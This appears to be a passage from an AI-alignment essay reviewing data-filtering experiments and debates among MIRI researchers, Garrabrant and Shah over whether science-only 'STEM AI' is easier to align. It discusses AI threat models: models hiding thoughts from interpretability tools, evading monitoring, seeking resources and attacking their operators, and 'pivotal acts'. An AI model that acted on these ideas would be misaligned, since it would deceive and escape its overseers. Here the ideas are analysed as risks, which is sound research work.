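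So far, filtering training data has set larger models back more than smaller ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens, which can remove medical phrases from a document and leave the rest. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, did slightly worse at biology, and showed no noticeable loss in other sciences.

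The filtered models could still recognize medical text as medical, and the best-filtered model was easier to teach to refuse medical questions than an unfiltered one. A STEM AI might likewise learn to refuse questions about people without understanding people. But Rathi and Radford warn that although filtering has worked better on larger models, this trend could reverse if much larger models learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

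Maiwald and colleagues' study is closer to STEM AI because its models learn only from protein sequences. The team removed viral proteins from the data and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models gained only 36% of the usual improvement in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% of it for other proteins. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for no more than about $80, even for the largest model.

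In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made the ignorance harder to undo. They removed medical documents from the training data, but every 50 steps they brought some back and adjusted the model to predict them worse. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Model size (parameters) | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression |
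|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, suppression raised the requirement about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens, but that is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Suppression would also be an odd fit for STEM AI, because the developers would have to train the model on human material to make it perform badly on that material.

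None of this shows that developers could filter out information about how people think. Medicine and virology are narrow subjects with their own vocabulary, whereas almost everything people write contains information about how they think. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. An understanding of people seems more like a general tendency, at least in how widely the evidence for it is spread through the data.

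A STEM AI's developers would therefore have to start with a short list of permitted sources instead of removing forbidden ones from the web. Even then, some information about people would get through. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scraps of it in English documents, and a scientific paper contains much more than scraps about its authors, who explain why they care about a problem and try to persuade skeptical colleagues. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, warn that labeling data is expensive at scale and that larger models, which learn from fewer examples, could pick up unwanted knowledge from small amounts of mislabeled text. They propose confining that knowledge to particular parts of the network during training, so that developers can delete those parts afterwards. Knowledge of people would be hard to confine if the model uses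 it everywhere.

A more modest version of the idea looks feasible. In a later experiment, O'Brien and three co-authors filtered out information about how to subvert oversight. The resulting models knew much less about that subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. Such a model would still understand people, but it would have to work out for itself how they monitor AI systems and how to evade that monitoring.

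## Would MIRI researchers expect a restricted system to be easier to align?

MIRI researchers would probably expect a restricted system to be somewhat easier to align, but not easy enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted an AI that was brilliant at engineering and bad at understanding people, if anyone could build one. But he and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, doubted that a system restricted enough to be safe could do anything that mattered. Neither seems to have judged microscope AI or STEM AI by name, so we have to infer their views from what they wrote about similar ideas. Their colleague Scott Garrabrant discussed STEM AI directly and was more hopeful about it.

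### The strawberry problem

In Yudkowsky's test case, an AI has to put two strawberries on a plate, "identical down to the cellular but not molecular level", and then do nothing else. Soares has explained what each part is for. Nobody can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so an AI that did it would have to be very capable. If it copied the strawberry rather than doing something else, its developers would have shown that they could direct it. If it then stopped, it would probably be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off.

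Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goal-concept identification*, considers a simpler version in which side effects don't matter. He asks only how to tell an AI that you want a real strawberry and not a plastic fake, so an AI that mugged someone to get a real one would still pass.

The full problem looks ideal for STEM AI, since it is all biology and engineering. In a 2022 review of alignment plans, Soares considered an even simpler task, turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It is simpler because the AI never has to stop, and diamond is just carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. He thinks we have basically no idea how to make a highly capable AI pursue even that. If he is right, most of the difficulty remains when the task has nothing to do with people.

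Some readers find the strawberry problem unnatural. One pointed out that about 1.8 people die every second, so an AI that cared about people would be unlikely to agree to make a strawberry and then do nothing more. The test might therefore be harder than the alignment problem people need to solve. The same reader would rather study how to make an AI care about dogs, because people care about dogs, which proves that a mind can. We know of no mind that wants one strawberry and nothing else. Whatever thinking produced the first strawberry would presumably start again and produce another.

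Others doubted that "nothing else" has a clear meaning, since the atoms have to come from somewhere. Some also doubted that the task needs a superhuman mind. One commenter guessed that a thousand people could do it in a hundred years by working through millions of small details, such as how to trigger cell division with light.

The objection about standing by is weaker against a STEM AI, which would stand by because it knew nothing about the people who were dying. The objection about stopping still applies in full, because not knowing about people would not make a system stop at one strawberry or keep to the laboratory space it already has.

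### Where MIRI researchers favored restriction

In March 2021 Yudkowsky commented on a draft by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra had written that people would probably need ways to supervise models more capable than almost all humans in almost all domains. He replied that you want an AI that is superhuman at engineering and worse than humans at modeling and manipulating people, "if such a thing is at all possible". Cotra added a footnote agreeing that such a system could be really good if people used it to reduce the danger from other AI projects.

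Yudkowsky's other comments supported something close to microscope AI. GPT-3 had clearly absorbed a lot of medical knowledge, but nobody knew where in the network it was or how to make the model use it. He had more hope for research that located this knowledge than for research that trained the model as a black box. He said he asked Chris Olah every year or two whether Olah had all the money he could use, and that he wished it were possible to spend a billion dollars on that work.

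This falls short of endorsing microscope AI, because Yudkowsky wanted the model to apply the knowledge itself. He also expected interpretability to provide only "a couple of warning lights". He thought developers in a race might ignore the warnings, which would stop once a model could hide its thoughts from the tools.

The closest thing to STEM AI in this circle's earlier writing is the behaviorist genie, described on Arbital, a website that hosted many of Yudkowsky's explanations of alignment. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie understands matter and technology but models minds only in ways its developers have approved. The name refers to behaviorist psychologists, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* counts this limit on modeling minds among the few restrictions that might make an AI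 safer without making it useless, and its *Task-directed AGI* suggests that such an AI might still be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology.

Kumar and Garrabrant expected benefits from avoiding human models. Such an AI would also avoid modeling distant superintelligences, which should help protect it from anthropic capture.

Enforcing the restriction would be difficult. Developers would need to recognize every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model something humans had partly affected, such as most objects in a laboratory. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI thought about it, but they couldn't keep up if the AI tried to open a new one every second. Developers would also still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe task-performing AI.

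Paul Christiano objected in a comment on the page. He would be shocked if people accepted such a massive loss of usefulness for safety, and he didn't think the restriction made the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI was under control until it started thinking about people, then something was deeply wrong with it and would cause trouble one way or another. He assumed MIRI would agree, but at least one MIRI researcher didn't.

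### Telling physics from psychology

In February 2021 Garrabrant debated human modeling with Rohin Shah, who was by then at DeepMind. Garrabrant's case for STEM AI combined three claims:

- AI can do powerful work in science and engineering without modeling people.
- Such an AI is safer than one that does model people.
- Its work could be enough to save the world.

He thought there was a moderate chance that this kind of AI would be significantly easier to align, and a small but not negligible chance that it would be enough. The chance of both being true still seemed high enough to him to deserve a lot of attention.

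His main argument had changed since *Thoughts on Human Models*. He now argued that overseers can more easily notice something wrong in an AI whose task doesn't require it to think about people. If an AI is designing a reactor and the people reading its internal activity see it representing the habits of the night-shift supervisor, they know that something has gone wrong, because the task doesn't require it to think about him. But if its job includes explaining the design to the supervisor, it has to represent what he knows and what will convince him, and the overseers have to work out whether it is trying to inform him or fool him.

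Garrabrant thought that after twenty years of serious effort people might learn to distinguish superintelligent thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. This is a better argument for STEM AI than the earlier ones because it requires less of the transparency tools. They would have to detect thoughts about people, but they wouldn't have to identify the model's intentions or, as the original version of microscope AI requires, rule out all optimization.

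Shah agreed that oversight is harder when the task is close to manipulation. But he first argued that how much a system models people depends mostly on its task and little on its training method. If so, even iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate people, could produce a physics AI with little information about them.

Garrabrant replied that human overseers judge how the system reached its answers as well as whether they are right, and that judgments of how it reached them contain a lot of information about the overseers. Shah accepted this. He guessed, using numbers he admitted were made up, that such feedback would give a physics system ten times as much information about people but a marketing system only 1% more.

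If people supervise STEM AI's reasoning, they teach it about themselves, but if they reward only correct answers, it may arrive at those answers in ways that nobody understands.

One of Shah's three further objections was that a system unable to learn reasoning from people has to discover it through something like evolution, which seemed much harder to him. He cited AlphaFold as proof that AI can do some science this way, but he would have bet against this approach producing AI that reasons well across all of science. Garrabrant admitted that the search might produce something alien. He considered this a different kind of risk from manipulation, and since nobody knew which was worse, he wanted people to work on both.

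Shah mostly believed that a somewhat superhuman STEM AI would know too little about people to turn on them successfully. But a far more capable one, if it had goals, would probably want more resources, so it would study the outside world, discover people there and learn about them quickly. Garrabrant didn't want anyone to rely on STEM AI forever. He imagined using it once, to invent brain scanning and enormous computers, and then running simulated people who could do the rest of the work. He called this plan silly and offered it only as a concrete example.

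Finally, Shah thought amplification was far more likely to succeed, and more than a hundred times as likely once he accounted for the need for a plan that used the system. Garrabrant had no plan that he thought likely to work. Shah was only a little more pessimistic than Garrabrant about each of the three claims, so they disagreed mostly about the alternative. Shah expected oversight of systems that model people to be good enough, and Garrabrant did not.

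An audience member asked whether a STEM AI should be allowed to study decision theory, the mathematics of how agents should choose. An AI that understood agents in general might attack whoever was running its computer, even without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found this less frightening than human modeling but still frightening, and Shah thought anyone pursuing STEM AI should probably exclude decision theory.

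Excluding decision theory would remove one of the mathematical subjects in which a STEM AI might have helped with alignment. Hubinger's claim that such a system is no use for alignment research would then be more plausible. The exclusion may also be impossible. Garrabrant worried that any very powerful system might have to think about agents, if only to decide how to direct its own effort, and he said that this would doom a lot of plans.

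### Does a narrow subject limit a system?

Cotra's draft said that there isn't really an alignment problem for Go, because winning and losing provide a perfect training signal. Yudkowsky answered that a perfect signal doesn't solve inner alignment. He said you could train a system on tic-tac-toe forever without danger, because it would soon play perfectly and have nothing left to learn. A real-world problem has no such ceiling below extreme superintelligence, so whatever is inside the system keeps getting smarter. He thought Go could resemble either case, depending on the training method.

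By this argument, confining an AI to protein design limits what it works on but not how intelligent it becomes.

Yudkowsky compared kinds of work in September 2021, in a long text conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far an AI could go in science before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky's remarks give a rough ranking, from least to most dangerous:

| Work | Yudkowsky's view |
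|---|---|
| Proving theorems that a computer can check | Plausibly much easier to do without building an agent |
| Analyzing data that the AI had no part in producing | More dangerous than mathematics, maybe less than active science |
| Planning experiments or engineering nanosystems | Lethally dangerous |
| Writing AI code or modeling human psychology in great detail | More dangerous still |

He said science is worse than mathematics, partly because people rather than computers have to judge the answers. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and search for experiments that will have particular effects on it, and that search is close to planning in general.

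Microscope AI's predictor belongs in the second row because it learns from records and influences nothing. Yudkowsky warned that even there, training might produce an active scientist because that was a simple way to solve the problem. STEM AI covers the first three rows, and Hubinger's hopes for nanotechnology place it clearly in the third.

Yudkowsky explained the danger with an analogy. An AI trained to drive only red cars may never drive a blue one, but you can't stop it from being able to, because the skill is the same. He thinks that doing science and taking over the world also share a great deal, and that people who don't understand what they share will always overestimate how easily the two abilities can be separated.

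Ngo replied that humans are a misleading example, because evolution shaped us to compete for power and hardly at all to do science. An AI trained on science could therefore be far better than us at science but much worse at seeking power. He also argued that a system wouldn't acquire long-term memory or self-awareness unless training rewarded them, and noted that GPT-3 could do some reasoning but barely pursued goals.

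Neither the filtering experiments nor the mathematical results of 2026 show which view is right. Filtering removes knowledge of a subject, but Yudkowsky is worried about a general skill at finding actions that produce results. The mathematical results came largely from general models rather than restricted ones.

### Safe, but for what?

Yudkowsky told Ngo that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, he would drop everything else and work on that. "If you can save the world using a rock," he said, "I can build you a very safe rock." But he couldn't think of a way to save the world just by proving theorems.

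He developed the point in a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He argues that a team with a safe, weak system hasn't solved anything, because six months later a less careful company will build a dangerous one. The team therefore needs to perform a "pivotal act", something big enough to stop everyone else from doing so. His stock example is to build nanomachines that destroy the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He says he wouldn't actually do this and uses it only to indicate how much power is necessary. He argues that no system weak enough to be safe is powerful enough to perform such an act.

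He applied the same reasoning to plans that rely on people to check an AI's work. A thirteenth-century engineer who saw the design of an air conditioner couldn't tell that cold air would come out, because he wouldn't know the physics. Similarly, people couldn't foresee everything a superhuman design would do.

This is a serious problem for a STEM AI that hands over finished designs. Microscope AI partly avoids it, since people are supposed to learn the physics and then design the machine themselves. But that is slow, and Yudkowsky thinks there might be only three months to two years between the first dangerous AI and the time when too many others have one.

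He also warns in his list that if developers train a model until their tools find no forbidden thoughts, they are partly selecting for forbidden thoughts the tools can't find. This applies to both transparency checks. Developers could still use the tools only to decide when to halt, but repeated restarts would bring back the weaker selection pressure that Kumar and Garrabrant described.

Soares's 2022 review reaches similar conclusions. It covers Eric Drexler's proposal to divide AI into separate narrow services with no goals of their own. Soares expects that either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. He would presumably say the same of STEM AI. He supports interpretability research but thinks it would solve the hard problem only under three conditions, all of which he is skeptical of: the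 tools keep working after a sudden jump in the AI's abilities, the AI happens to have a design that lets people direct it, and people understand that design well enough to do so.

These criticisms depend heavily on the claim that only a pivotal act is enough, whereas Hubinger asks only that a proposal lower the overall risk. The audience also disagreed about this when Garrabrant and Shah took questions. One person thought that whoever invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could surely have found some strategic use for them. Shah doubted it, unless the inventor was already a great power. Someone else pointed out that even a team that took over the world would still have to make AI safe afterwards.

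If governments or leading companies could agree to slow down, a restricted system wouldn't need to overpower anyone, and a modest one that produced medicines or materials might be worth having. In his review, Soares encouraged people to try for such agreements but didn't think the world was anywhere close to reaching them.

### The case against building it at all

Yudkowsky and Soares have since concluded that their own alignment research failed, and they stopped focusing on it because no new direction seemed promising enough. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue against building superintelligent AI, which they believe would necessarily end humanity. They discussed this view that September with the podcaster Sam Harris (2025) in *Can We Survive AI?*.

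The book's title suggests that restricting a superintelligence to scientific knowledge would not make it safe. A weaker STEM AI might be harmless, but in the MIRI researchers' view it wouldn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence.
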